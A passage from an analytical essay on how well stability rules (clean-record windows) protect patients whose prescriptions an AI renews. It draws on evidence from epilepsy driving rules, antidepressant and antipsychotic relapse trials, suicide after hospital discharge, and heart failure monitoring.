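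In the table, "half the risk" compares the admitted patients with the excluded patients. The admitted patients' 2 percent risk is only a sixth below the average for everyone. If their risk were half the average, they could never account for more than half of the failures.

The gamma model gives similar results. With an average of 0.30 and a = 1, a one-year window admits 77 percent of patients, who have 59 percent of next year's events. With a = 0.25, it admits 82 percent of patients, who have 37 percent of the events. A rule can therefore sort patients quite well and still leave a large part of the harm unsupervised.

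A patient deciding whether to use the AI should care mainly about the first figure. A regulator needs both, because the second shows how much of the harm the remaining safeguards must handle. Neither figure measures harm that the AI causes, since many of the 160 failures would also have happened under a doctor's care.

### From an acceptable risk to a seizure-free interval

The rule on driving after a seizure is probably the best-studied stability rule. In many countries, people who have a seizure must stop driving until they have gone a set period without another. Seizures come on within seconds, often without warning, and researchers have measured how the risk of another one changes over time.

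The Second European Working Group on Epilepsy and Driving's *Epilepsy and Driving in Europe* (2005) explains how to convert a tolerable level of risk into a number of months. The group, which advised the European Union's driving licence committee, first looked at differences in risk that society already accepts, including accident rate ratios of 7 for men under 25 and about 3 for people over 75. It decided that a driver with epilepsy could reasonably have about three times the ordinary risk.

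The group then calculated the yearly chance of a seizure, r, that would produce this relative risk, R, using the formula r = (R − 1)F/(DX). F is the ordinary yearly rate of fatal crashes per driver, about 1 in 7,000. D is the share of time a driver spends at the wheel, which the group put at 4.2 percent, or an hour a day. X is the chance that a seizure at the wheel leads to a death. The group assumed that 60 percent of such seizures cause a crash and 3 percent of crashes are fatal, so X is 0.018. The formula sets the extra deaths from seizures, rDX, equal to the extra deaths the group would accept, (R − 1)F.

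With R = 3, a person can have about a 37 percent chance of a seizure in the coming year and still be no more dangerous than many licensed drivers, because most seizures happen when the person is not driving. The group recommended a limit between 20 and 40 percent for cars. For lorries and buses, it allowed for five times as much driving, crashes with three times the toll, and a higher chance that a seizure causes a crash. Together these make the danger about 20 times greater, and the group kept an existing limit of 2 percent. Cardiologists multiply probabilities in a similar way for drivers with heart disease.

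The last step is to find how long people must stay free of seizures before their risk over the following year drops to the limit. On the group's curves, a limit of 40 percent meant waiting about three months after a single seizure and six months after several. European countries have since adopted 20 percent for cars, which means a longer wait. DVLA's *Neurological disorders*, the current guidance from Britain's driver licensing agency, requires car drivers to wait six months after an isolated seizure and 12 months if they have epilepsy. Lorry and bus drivers must wait five years after an isolated seizure and ten years if they have epilepsy, without taking epilepsy medication during that time.

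A different limit can give a different answer. *When is it safe to return to driving following first-ever seizure?*, a study of 1,386 patients, calculated that the monthly risk of recurrence falls to 2.5 percent eight months after an unprovoked first seizure and five months after a provoked one. Among patients who had another seizure, 2 percent had it while driving, about half the share predicted by the European group's figure for time spent driving. Some of those patients may have stopped driving by then, so this does not prove that the group was too cautious.

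The European group also distinguished individual risk from total harm. It calculated the increase in accidents across the population as A = P(R − 1), where P is the share of drivers who have the condition and R is their accident risk relative to other drivers. If 0.3 percent of drivers have epilepsy and society accepts a 1 percent rise in accidents, R could be as high as 4.3. The group preferred to limit R directly. It thought patients would find that easier to accept, and that a limit on A would be unfair to people with common diseases, who would face stricter rules than people with rare ones. Limiting only R keeps total harm small when P is 0.3 percent, but if AI came to handle a large share of all prescriptions, the same individual risk would add up to far more harm.

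### How risk falls after a seizure

The evidence behind the British interval comes largely from MESS, a trial that compared immediate with delayed drug treatment for people who had had one or more seizures. Bonnett, Tudur-Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Risk of recurrence after a first seizure and implications for driving*, analysed the adults and older teenagers in the trial who had had only one. Among those who went six months without another seizure, the risk of having one in the next 12 months was 14 percent for those who had started treatment and 18 percent for those who had not. The 18 percent estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 23 percent, so the true risk could have been above the limit.

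Bonnett, Marson and colleagues (2014), in *External Validation of a Prognostic Model for Seizure Recurrence*, then pooled MESS with three other groups of patients from Britain, Italy and Australia, over 2,000 people in all. To find the risk after six clean months, they divided the probability of staying seizure-free for 18 months by the probability of staying seizure-free for six, and subtracted the result from one. They did the same for longer intervals:

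| Months without a seizure | Risk in the next 12 months, treated at once | Risk in the next 12 months, treatment delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 percent | 18 percent |
| 12 | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| 18 | 6 percent | 9 percent |
| 24 | 7 percent | 7 percent |

The risk drops by almost half between six and 12 months and then changes much less. This is roughly what one would expect if the people who were always likely to relapse do so in the early months, and the rest relapse at a steady rate. But the brain may also recover with time, so the curve isn't proof of that explanation. The risk may also fall below 7 percent eventually. The European group found a few studies that suggested a recurrence rate of about 2 percent a year after five years, which is consistent with the five-year wait for lorry drivers.

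Risk also varies widely around the averages. Among untreated people with a normal brain scan but an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), the risk took 7.4 months to fall below 20 percent if the seizure had no known cause, and 11.7 months if it stemmed from an earlier brain injury or disease. Two drivers who have each gone six months without a seizure can therefore be on opposite sides of the limit.

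Even with these factors, we can't tell who will have a seizure. The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher risk to the person who relapses first. Guessing would score 0.5, and Bonnett and colleagues found that their model scored 0.59 in MESS and between 0.59 and 0.66 in the other groups. In most of those other groups, it predicted fairly well how many people would relapse, but it was poor at identifying them. A stability rule built on such data might keep the average risk under a limit but help little with individual cases.

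Recurrence curves also go out of date. *The impact of the new definition of epilepsy* reported that 19.4 percent of patients in a newer group had another seizure within a year of their first, compared with 36 percent in earlier literature. The newer group left out children with some hard-to-treat epilepsies, which may explain part of the gap. An AI company that borrowed a curve from an old study could be wrong by a factor of two.

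A clean record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. *Antiseizure Medication Withdrawal in Seizure-Free Patients* (2021), a review for American neurologists, cites one good study of adults who had been free of seizures for two years. Their long-term risk of recurrence was 15 percent if they tapered off their medication and 7 percent if they stayed on it. DVLA's *Appendices* therefore advise most drivers to stop driving while they withdraw from epilepsy medication and for six months afterwards, however long they have been well. Legion's bar on recent changes of drug or dose makes sense for the same reason.

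### Do longer intervals prevent crashes?

In 1999, Gregory Krauss and colleagues studied crashes directly, rather than the risk of seizures that can lead to them. *The Link of Clinical Risk Factors for Epilepsy Patients* (1999), a commentary on their work, describes how they found 61 patients at a large clinic who had crashed during a seizure. They excluded 11 who had crashed during their first seizure and matched the other 50 with 50 patients who had epilepsy but had never crashed. The patients who crashed had been having an average of 2.9 seizures a month, compared with 0.6 for those who had not.

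Tolchin, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Seizures, Driver Licensure, and Medical Reporting Update*, give the results by seizure-free interval. The odds ratio compares the odds of having crashed for drivers who had been free of seizures for at least the stated time with the odds for the rest:

| Time without a seizure | Odds ratio for a crash | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 months | 0.43 | 0.15 to 1.4 |
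| At least 6 months | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| At least 12 months | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.47 |

Longer intervals are associated with much lower odds of a crash, but with only 100 patients the estimates are very uncertain, and the three-month result is compatible with no effect. The study also can't be used to estimate anyone's yearly risk, because the researchers selected equal numbers of people who had and hadn't crashed.

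The Second European Working Group on Epilepsy and Driving concluded from this study that a 12-month interval would have prevented 93 percent of the accidents, and a six-month interval 85 percent. Those percentages equal one minus the odds ratios, so they describe how much lower the odds of an accident were for drivers with long clean intervals. They would equal the share of accidents prevented only if every driver who crashed had not yet completed the interval, and if making those drivers wait would have made them as safe as people who had been well that long. This looks like the same confusion between individual risk and share of failures, in an official report by specialists.

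The 11 patients whom Krauss and colleagues set aside were 18 percent of those who had crashed, and the European group attributes about 15 percent of seizure-related accidents to first seizures. A required seizure-free interval could not have kept these people off the road, because they had no earlier seizure to count from.

Others have had seizures that nobody recognised. The American Academy of Neurology's *Seizures While Driving and Why It's Important to Diagnose Epilepsy ASAP* (2023) describes a study of 447 people with focal epilepsy, the most common kind. Before their diagnosis, 23 of them had a seizure while driving, and for six of the 23 it was their first seizure. The other 17 had already had seizures, which would have mattered to a licensing authority, but their records showed no diagnosis. The researchers estimated that seizures before diagnosis may cause nearly 4,000 crashes a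 year in the United States. That is a large extrapolation from 23 people, but it suggests that much of the danger comes from drivers whom the rule has no reason to stop.

### What happened when Arizona shortened its interval

If clean time predicts risk, requiring less of it might lead to more crashes. *Seizure-related motor vehicle crashes in Arizona* (Drazkowski, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) compares the three years before and the three years after the state cut the seizure-free interval it required of drivers from 12 months to three. Seizure-related crashes rose from 125 to 136, but people also drove more. The rate per mile driven was almost unchanged (relative risk 0.98, 95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.24). Deaths in these crashes fell, while crashes involving several vehicles increased. The study therefore rules out a large increase in the crash rate, but not a 20 percent increase.

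This is consistent with Krauss and colleagues. A person who has been seizure-free for a year can be much safer than one who has been seizure-free for three months, but the total number of crashes can still barely change if few involve drivers between those two points. The change in the law directly affected only people who had been seizure-free for between three and 12 months. It made no difference to first seizures or to drivers who already ignored the old rule.

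Many patients who are barred from driving because of seizures seem to drive anyway. When Belgium required two years without a seizure, a group of neurologists there estimated that 70 percent of their barred patients still drove, according to the European group. Pennsylvania cut its required seizure-free period from six months to three in March 2026. Andrea Synowiec, a neurologist who had pressed for the change, said in Altoona Mirror's *AHN doc aids driving regs update* (2026) that patients can lose their jobs because of a longer ban and that many of them ignore it.

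A strict rule can also make the record it depends on less reliable. Tolchin and colleagues report that where doctors must tell the authorities about seizures, more patients admit to withholding information from their doctors, and that such laws do not reduce crashes. They recommend a minimum seizure-free interval of three months, with longer intervals for patients with particular risk factors. Patients who learn that a psychiatric hospital stay will end their quick refills for a year also have an incentive to withhold information, though a weaker one, since they can still get the drug from a clinician.

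### What AI rules usually lack

Driving regulators can state the risk they are willing to accept. Bonnett and colleagues acknowledge that the 20 percent limit is arbitrary, but people can see it and dispute it. Anyone who prefers a 10 percent limit can see from the recurrence curves that it would mean waiting about a year instead of six months.

The reported terms of Legion's pilot include a 12-month window, but no maximum acceptable risk and no curve showing that patients' risk falls to that level by 12 months. The window may well be sensible, but without these a reader cannot tell whether six months would have been enough or whether even 24 months would leave too much risk.

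An AI rule for prescriptions is also harder to calibrate than a driving rule. A seizure-free interval is always measured from a seizure, the same event the regulator wants to prevent. Legion's rule uses hospital stays and dose changes to guard against mania, suicide attempts, side effects and other harms, and the risk of each may change differently over time. The rule also applies to people who have never been in a psychiatric hospital. For them, 12 months without a stay does not measure recovery, and a risk curve from recently discharged patients would not describe their risk.

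To give its rule a similar basis, Utah would have to choose a harm, such as an emergency admission within 90 days of a renewal, and decide how often it would accept that harm. It would then have to follow patients with clean records of different lengths and count how many suffer it. It would need to include patients the rule turns away, because otherwise it couldn't tell how much of the low risk among the others was due to the rule.

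## Relapse among stable psychiatric patients

Eleven of the 13 drugs named on Legion's list are antidepressants. Patients who take them probably have a yearly chance of leaving the stable state well above the 10 percent in the last section's example. The best estimates come from trials in which some stable patients stop their drug and the rest continue, because those who continue resemble patients whose prescriptions are renewed.

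### Patients who felt well enough to stop

The trial whose patients most closely match Legion's is ANTLER, which Lewis, Marston and colleagues reported in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021). It took place in 150 English general practices. Participants were between 18 and 74 and had a history of at least two episodes of depression or more than two years on antidepressants. They had taken a standard dose of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine or mirtazapine for at least the past nine months, and Legion's AI can renew all four drugs. They had recovered from their latest episode and felt well enough to consider stopping their medication.

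A computerised interview about the past week's symptoms screened out anyone who was currently depressed. In effect, the participants had met a stability rule and then passed a careful check on the day they joined. Their average score on a standard depression questionnaire was just under 4 out of 27, indicating very few symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to continue their drug and 240 to come off it. Most of those coming off took half their dose daily for a month, then half their dose every other day for a month, and then a placebo. The capsules looked the same, so neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Within 52 weeks, 56 percent of those who came off their drug had relapsed, compared with 39 percent of those who continued. The hazard ratio was 2.06 (95 percent confidence interval 1.56 to 2.70), so at any given time, among patients who had not yet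 relapsed, those who had come off their drug were about twice as likely to relapse.

The 39 percent is a base rate for stable patients whose prescriptions are renewed. Among the relapses in this group with known dates, a quarter came within six weeks and half within 19 weeks. So about 9 percent of the patients who continued had relapsed by six weeks into the trial, and about 19 percent by 19 weeks. A 90-day renewal, which Doctronic's AI may grant, ends between those two points. Better questions on the first day would have made little difference, because these patients were well when they answered.

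The trial also shows the harm of refusing a refill. Stopping medication led to roughly one extra relapse for every six people who stopped, even though most of them tapered over two months. Someone whose refill request gets stuck in a queue has to stop all at once.

### How high is the base rate?

ANTLER defined relapse broadly, as low mood or loss of interest for at least two weeks, plus one other symptom such as tiredness or poor sleep. Many of these relapses may have been mild or short, because the average depression score among those who continued was about the same at the end of the year as at the start.

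Lewis and colleagues recorded no deaths and no suicide attempts. That is reassuring about ordinary relapses but provides little evidence about rare disasters. If none of 478 people has an event in a year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000.

Several features of the trial could make 39 percent too high for Legion's patients. More than 90 percent of participants had experienced at least three episodes of depression. Only 6 percent of the people the researchers approached responded, and they may not have been typical. In the group that continued treatment, 30 percent stopped taking their trial capsules early, so some of that group's relapses may have happened off the drug.

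Other studies have found lower rates. *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder* pooled 40 studies with 8,890 patients and found that 20.9 percent relapsed on an antidepressant and 39.7 percent on a placebo. In *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, a trial among long-term users in primary care, 11 percent of the control patients who stayed on their drug relapsed. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* (Vinkers, Kupka and colleagues, 2024), a review of six classes of psychiatric drug, puts the one-year relapse rate at 20 percent for people who continue antidepressants and 25 percent for those who continue antipsychotics.

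If the hazard is constant over the year, these rates imply the following risks for a 90-day renewal:

| Patients who continue treatment | Relapse in a year | Hazard per year | Relapse in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants, ANTLER | 39 percent | 0.49 | 11 percent |
| Antidepressants, Vinkers and colleagues | 20 percent | 0.22 | 5 percent |
| Antipsychotics, Vinkers and colleagues | 25 percent | 0.29 | 7 percent |

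Of 10,000 patients given a 90-day antidepressant renewal, between 500 and 1,100 would relapse before their supply ran out, whether an AI or a doctor had renewed the drug. The drug would still be right for most of those who relapsed, and the failure would be that nobody noticed they were getting worse.

Relapse rates for antidepressants and antipsychotics are also closer than one might expect. Utah's ban on antipsychotics keeps out patients whose relapses tend to be more dangerous but may not be much more frequent.

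### How quickly psychosis returns

Because of that ban, research on psychotic relapse can't provide a relapse rate for Legion's patients, and much of it concerns people who stop treatment. The research is still useful here because researchers have closely studied how fast relapses develop.

*The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013) reviewed eight studies of people who reduced or stopped their medication after a first episode of psychosis. Four of the studies found that close to 80 percent had symptoms again within a year. Two found that about 95 percent did within two years.

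The review also describes the period just before relapse in the reviewers' own patients. Average scores at each visit can hide any worsening before a relapse, because people relapse at different times. Emsley and colleagues therefore lined up the records by date of relapse and worked backwards. They found no gradual worsening, and patients were still in remission at the last visit before they relapsed. Caregivers recalled an average of 16 days between the first recognisable signs and the return of psychosis, and several patients relapsed within days.

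Some other studies in the review found more warning before relapse. In one, 75 percent of relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks before. In another, about half of patients and 68 percent of family members said noticeable symptoms began at least a week before relapse, although 7 to 8 percent of patients said they began less than a day before. Emsley and colleagues accept that more frequent assessments with more sensitive questionnaires might have detected subtler signs in their own patients.

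Even if signs always appear before a relapse, someone has to ask about them at the right time. Suppose they begin 16 days before a relapse and the patient answers questions only when requesting a refill. If refills come every 30 days, the chance that one falls within those 16 days is 16/30, or 53 percent. With refills every 90 days it is 18 percent, and with only a clinic visit every six months it is about 9 percent. Even flawless questions would miss relapses with no check in those 16 days. Depression may develop more slowly than psychosis, which would give a refill check a better chance of catching it.

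A problem discovered late can cause lasting harm. Emsley and colleagues report that about one in six of their first-episode patients no longer responded to treatment after a relapse. They also note that studies disagree about whether psychosis itself makes the illness harder to treat.

### What years of stability add

Emsley and colleagues concluded that longer treatment before stopping does not lower the risk of relapse. Their evidence is thin because it comes from comparing small studies that defined relapse in different ways. The study with the longest treatment, two years, had the highest relapse rate, but it included only 33 people.

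A much larger study supports them on people who stop treatment, but it also shows that a long clean record is a good sign in people who continue. Tiihonen, Tanskanen and Taipale (2018), in *20-Year Nationwide Follow-Up Study*, used national registers to follow 8,719 people in Finland after their first hospital stay for schizophrenia. They matched each person who stopped antipsychotics with someone who had been treated for as long and continued. Neither had been back in hospital. They then compared how often people in the two groups returned to a psychiatric hospital or died.

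The table gives rates per 100 person-years, so a rate of 10 means ten events among 100 people followed for a year. Multiplying the rate among those who continued by the hazard ratio gives a rough rate for those who stopped:

| Time on treatment | Rate if continued | Hazard ratio for stopping | Rough rate if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10.7 | 1.88 | 20 |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.2 | 2.12 | 22 |
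| 2 to 5 years | 6.4 | 3.26 | 21 |
| 5 years or more | 5.8 | 7.28 | 42 |

Among people who continued, the rate fell by almost half as their clean record grew longer. This gives stability rules some support, but nearly all of the fall came after the second year. The rate was barely lower for people with one to two clean years than for people with less than one, so a 12-month window would have achieved little in this group.

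Among people who stopped their medication, the relapse rate was about the same whether they had been stable for six months or four years. The 42 in the last row is very uncertain, because the hazard ratio behind it could be anywhere from 2.78 to 19.05. But there is no sign that a long stable period made it safer to stop. An AI that sees four years of punctual refills could therefore underestimate the risk of relapse if the patient has recently stopped taking the tablets.

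In *Commentary on the Finnish analysis of first episode schizophrenia outcomes* (2018), the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff doubts that the study shows any harm from stopping. She points out that the researchers did not assign patients at random and matched them on little more than time on treatment, so those who stopped may already have been sicker or had less support. Most of those who stopped also had a short follow-up, with a median of about four months.

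Tiihonen and colleagues considered whether people stop treatment because they are already relapsing. They argue against this, noting that few relapses came in the first six months. The groups may still have differed in other ways, and Moncrieff is right that a randomised trial would be more convincing.

This dispute is mostly about causes. A stability rule only has to predict, and the falling relapse rate among people who continued helps with that, whatever its cause.

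### How much past relapses predict

Patients who have relapsed more often also tend to relapse again sooner. *Predicting time to relapse in patients with schizophrenia* (Jørgensen, Bøg et al., 2021) followed 2,994 people in Sweden from their first discharge from a psychiatric hospital and counted any later psychiatric stay of at least seven days as a relapse. The median time from discharge to the first relapse was 1.52 years. The median time to the next relapse was 1.23 years after one relapse, 0.89 years after two, and 0.22 years (about 11 weeks) after ten.

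The researchers, most of whom worked for drug companies, suggest that each relapse makes the next one come sooner. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if relapses had no such effect and some people were simply more prone to relapse. Only 49 people had ten relapses within the ten-year study, and they must have been relapsing quickly all along.

Either way, a single past relapse shortened the median time by only about a fifth, while a long history shortened it far more. Legion's hospital criterion concerns the past year, and the reported terms of the pilot don't mention a lifetime count. The criterion would admit a patient on sertraline who has been in a psychiatric hospital six times, most recently 13 months ago, but turn away someone whose only stay ended 11 months ago. The Swedish results suggest that a rule should consider both how recent the last stay was and how many there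 have been.

### Attempts to identify people who will stay well

Some patients never relapse, even without medication, and a rule for identifying them would be valuable. Krivoy, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025), in *Is it Possible To Identify Patients After Their First Hospitalization*, looked for such patients among 3,218 people in Sweden and Israel who had been hospitalized once for psychosis and then filled no antipsychotic prescriptions. The researchers followed them for up to seven years and tested whether age, sex, diagnosis, social position, substance use and other medication predicted a second hospital stay or death.

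Being male raised the hazard by 57 percent, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia raised it by 85 percent. The researchers found no characteristic associated with a lower risk, though this is partly a matter of wording, since a higher risk for men means a lower one for women. But the women's risk was still too high to call them safe. About 16 percent of the Swedish women had a second stay or died, compared with 27 percent of the men.

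The rate of the outcome differed more between the two countries than between the sexes. It was 24 percent among the Swedish patients and 52 percent among the Israeli ones, perhaps partly because far more of the Israelis had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. A company that calibrated a stability rule in one place could badly misjudge the risk in another.

Correll, Rubio and Kane argue in a 2025 commentary, *Benefits and risks of antipsychotic discontinuation*, that no validated method comes near 80 percent accuracy in predicting which people with schizophrenia will stay well after stopping antipsychotics. They estimate that 3 to 20 percent will. At those rates, predicting that every patient will relapse would be right at least 80 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. A useful method would have to find a group in which few people relapse, and Krivoy and colleagues could not find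 such a group in registry data.

The evidence on depression is similar. Vinkers and colleagues mention two possible predictors of relapse after stopping antidepressants: how strongly a low mood brings back negative thinking, and how long a person takes to decide whether a reward is worth the effort. Neither is firmly established, and neither would appear in a pharmacy record.

### Suicide and the one-year hospital criterion

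The best argument for Legion's hospital criterion is that it excludes people when their risk of suicide is highest, in the first days and weeks after they leave a psychiatric hospital. By some estimates, as many as 9 percent of all suicides happen within a day of discharge. The criterion also doesn't depend on what people say about suicidal thoughts.

Evidence from an online service supports this. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* used coroners' reports to study former patients of MindSpot, an Australian online clinic, who died by suicide. More than half had been in a psychiatric hospital in the six months before they died. The researchers call this group atypical because it included more severely ill people than studies of the general population do.

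Most people who die by suicide have had no inpatient psychiatric care in the year before death. Estimates of the share who have had it go up to 41 percent. *People Who Die by Suicide Without Receiving Mental Health Services* (Tang, Reily and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that most have had no contact with mental health professionals in that year.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much the criterion alone could reduce the suicide rate. Let a be the share of suicides that occur among people with a recent admission, and e the share of all patients whom the criterion excludes. The suicide rate among the remaining patients is then (1 − a)/(1 − e) times the original rate. The results below assume that 2 percent of patients have had a recent admission. That figure and the two lower values of a are invented.

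| Suicides among people with a recent admission (a) | Suicides left among admitted patients, out of 100 | Fall in the suicide rate among admitted patients |
|---|---|---|
| 41 percent | 59 | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 | 8 percent |

In the top row, the criterion excludes one patient in 50, and those patients account for 41 percent of the suicides. The other 59 percent are among the patients whom the AI may handle alone.

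General population figures probably understate the share of suicides among Legion's patients that the criterion could cover, because many people who die by suicide were never in treatment and could not have been Legion patients. If 40 of every 100 people who die by suicide had been in psychiatric care, and 20 of those 40 had recently been in hospital, the criterion would cover 20 percent of all suicides but half of those among people in care. The MindSpot figure suggests this is at least possible.

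The criterion can miss patients whom a study would count as recently admitted, because researchers count back from the date of death, while Legion's AI can only count back from the date of the request. If a patient renews in March, enters hospital in April and dies in May, a study will record a recent admission, but the AI had no admission to find in March. According to the MindSpot study, nearly all of the former patients who died had either been in the care of a face-to-face service or seen a clinician in person after they used the online clinic. For some of them, the hospital stay may also have come after they used the clinic. The criterion would stop a later renewal if the patient lived to request one and the AI had a record of the stay.

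Other entries in health records could help. Del Pozo Banos, Lloyd and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Contacts Prior to Suicide*, studied 1,031 people in Wales who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. In the year before death, 28.5 percent had sought care after harming themselves. Emergency departments can treat people for self-harm and send them home without a psychiatric hospital stay, so a rule that included these visits as a separate criterion would catch some people whom the hospital criterion misses.

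Of the 1,031, 98.3 percent had been in contact with some part of the health service during that year, so there were chances to help them. But contact by itself is useless as a warning sign, because most people in psychiatric care see a clinician in the course of a year, and Legion requires it.

### Who relapses, and when

Relapse is more likely in people who have relapsed many times, stopped their medication, been diagnosed with schizophrenia or just left hospital. Much of this information is recorded somewhere. Legion's rule doesn't appear to use all of it, and a rule that used more could probably sort patients better.

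Much less is known about when a stable person will relapse. The months after stopping a drug and the weeks after discharge are both dangerous, and Legion's rule partly covers them by excluding people with recent medication changes or hospital stays. Outside those periods, little helps predict when a relapse will come. ANTLER's participants were well when they joined, and those who relapsed on continued treatment did so at widely different times over the following year. Emsley and colleagues' patients were in remission at the visit before they relapsed.

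A shorter supply could help with timing, while a longer look-back window would do little. At ANTLER's relapse rate, about 11 percent of patients would relapse before the end of a 90-day supply, compared with about 4 percent for a 30-day supply. The shorter supply would give the AI a chance to ask about symptoms two months sooner, but it would triple the number of requests and wouldn't prevent any relapses.

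## Sudden worsening in heart failure and other chronic illness

Doctors can usually find out that a stable psychiatric patient is getting worse only by asking. For chronic physical illnesses, they can often also use measurements, such as weight or blood test results. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for several of these illnesses, including heart failure.

Many chronic diseases cause little trouble for long periods because the body compensates for them. A weak heart pumps less blood with each beat, so it beats faster, and the kidneys retain salt and water to maintain blood pressure. Decompensation occurs when these adjustments no longer make up for the disease. In heart failure, the extra fluid then collects in the lungs and legs, and the patient becomes breathless and may need hospital treatment. A year without decompensation means that the body has coped so far, but a patient with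 plenty of reserve and one with almost none can have the same record.

Fluid usually builds up over days or weeks, and instruments can detect it. But heart failure can also kill by suddenly disrupting the heart's rhythm, sometimes with no prodrome (early symptoms). A check that is good at finding fluid may not help prevent these deaths.

### Heart failure patients with clean records

The PARADIGM-HF trial compared a newer heart failure drug, sacubitril/valsartan, with an older one, enalapril. *Efficacy of Sacubitril/Valsartan Relative to a Prior Decompensation* (Solomon, Claggett and colleagues, 2016) grouped the trial's patients by how long before the trial they were last hospitalized for heart failure. All had hearts that pumped weakly and had taken steady doses of their main heart drugs for at least four weeks. The trial excluded anyone in acute decompensation, so its patients had already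 met a loose stability rule.

The researchers followed them for a median of 27 months and counted deaths from cardiovascular disease and hospital stays for heart failure. The hazard ratios below allow for other differences between the groups:

| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Patients | Hazard relative to "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months before | 1,611 | 1.46 |
| 3 to 6 months before | 1,009 | 1.46 |
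| 6 to 12 months before | 886 | 1.29 |
| More than 12 months before | 1,746 | 1.26 |
| Never | 3,125 | 1.00 |

Risk falls with time since a hospital stay, but it is almost the same just before and just after 12 months, the cutoff in Legion's rule for psychiatric stays. A 12-month rule would have excluded 42 percent of these patients. Judging from the hazard ratios, the remaining 58 percent would still have had about 52 percent of the events.

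The trial may make a clean record look less useful than it is. Patients who had not been in hospital in the past 12 months needed slightly higher levels of natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases, to join than recently hospitalised patients did. The trial therefore selected sicker people with clean records, and the gap between the two groups could be wider in ordinary practice.

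The absolute risks were high in every group. Among patients who had never been hospitalized for heart failure, 20 percent had one of the counted events and 17 percent died. Among those hospitalized for it in the previous three months, 29 percent had an event and 19 percent died. The difference in deaths was small partly because the patients who had never been hospitalized were about three years older on average.

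Another reason may be how the stable patients died. In their discussion, Solomon and colleagues report that 51 percent of first events in stable patients were cardiovascular deaths, and that 60 percent of those deaths were sudden. Their results section gives the 51 percent as a share of the patients who died, which yields a lower count. On either reading, roughly 160 to 190 of the 3,125 patients who had never been in hospital for heart failure (5 to 6 percent) died suddenly before any such stay, so sudden death was "the first (and last) manifestation of instability".

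A doctor who reviewed each refill might not have prevented many of these deaths, but a doctor can change treatment as well as renew it. Only 14 percent of the patients who had never been in hospital had an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop some fatal rhythms. The newer drug also worked about as well in the most stable patients as in the least stable, lowering the risk of cardiovascular death by at least 25 percent in both groups. Solomon and colleagues warn of "therapeutic inertia", in which doctors leave treatment alone because a patient seems stable. An AI that may renew drugs but not change them would make it easier to leave treatment alone. This gives some support to the Utah licensing board's complaint about patients who stay on outdated treatment, though many doctors evidently leave stable patients on old drugs too.

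*Importance of clinical worsening of heart failure* (Okumura, 2016), another analysis of PARADIGM-HF, found that counting only hospital stays underestimates how often the disease worsens. Doctors treat some episodes in an emergency department or by increasing a patient's drugs at a clinic. A rule for heart failure should therefore also check for dose increases and emergency visits. Doctronic's fill records should show most of the dose increases, but often not the emergency visits.

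### How far sudden death can be predicted

Patients with worse heart failure are more likely to die suddenly, so their risk is partly predictable. *Development and external validation of prognostic models to predict sudden and pump-failure death* used data from PARADIGM-HF and another trial, ATMOSPHERE. Patients with more limiting symptoms had a 38 percent higher hazard of sudden death than those with milder symptoms, and a 52 percent higher hazard of death from pump failure, in which the heart gradually becomes too weak to pump enough blood. Patients who had previously had a heart attack had a 53 percent higher hazard of sudden death than those who hadn't.

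Facts like these can help a doctor decide who needs a defibrillator, but they are little help with a refill request on a given day. A heart attack eight years ago is on the record every day, so it can't be used to tell when a cardiac arrest is near. New symptoms would be more helpful if they reliably came before an arrest. *The role of contributing factors, triggers, and prodromal symptoms*, a review of research on cardiac arrests outside hospital, describes a study of 9,361 arrests with cardiac causes. In 62 percent of them, no one reported any warning symptom, and only 5 percent involved reported cardiac symptoms. Witnesses may not have known about every symptom, so the true share without warning could be lower. Even so, questions about chest pain would probably miss most of these people.

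### Sensors that detect fluid

Fluid build-up is much easier to detect. Some heart failure patients already have an implanted device that corrects their heartbeat. HeartLogic, an algorithm from the manufacturer Boston Scientific, uses the device's sensors to look for decompensation. It combines measurements of heart sounds, breathing, heart rate, activity and the electrical resistance of the chest, which changes as fluid collects there, into one index. When the index passes a threshold, it alerts the patient's clinic.

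*A Multisensor Algorithm Predicts Heart Failure Events in Patients With Implanted Devices* (Boehmer, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports the MultiSENSE study, which developed the algorithm on 500 patients and tested it on another 400. In 320 patient-years, the test group had 50 heart failure events, defined as hospital admissions for heart failure or unscheduled visits for intravenous treatment. The algorithm detected 70 percent of them (95 percent confidence interval 55 to 82 percent). The median warning time was 34 days, and three quarters of the detected events had at least 19 days' warning.

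There were also 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient-year, or about 470 across the test group, compared with about 35 detected events. A clinic that responded to every alert would therefore have responded to about 13 unexplained ones for each event it had a chance to prevent.

Later studies report fewer false alerts, partly because they count them differently. *Performance of a HeartLogic Based Care Path*, a study of heart failure patients in routine care, found a sensitivity of 79 percent, a specificity of 88 percent and 0.23 unexplained alerts per patient-year. But it tested whether alerts detected impending fluid retention, a broader target than the admissions and intravenous treatment used in MultiSENSE. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*, a review, describes a study of 104 patients with 0.37 unexplained alerts per patient-year. That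 study counted an alert as meaningful if clinicians acted on it, so some false alarms that led to treatment may have counted as successes.

If fluid starts to build up 34 days before a crisis, a refill request every 30 days would always fall within that period, and one every 90 days would do so 38 percent of the time. But a chatbot has only the patient's answers and records, and according to the study of routine care, symptoms typically appear relatively late. A patient could truthfully report no breathlessness while an implanted sensor was already producing an alert. Asking about recent weight gain might help, if the patient owns a scale and uses it.

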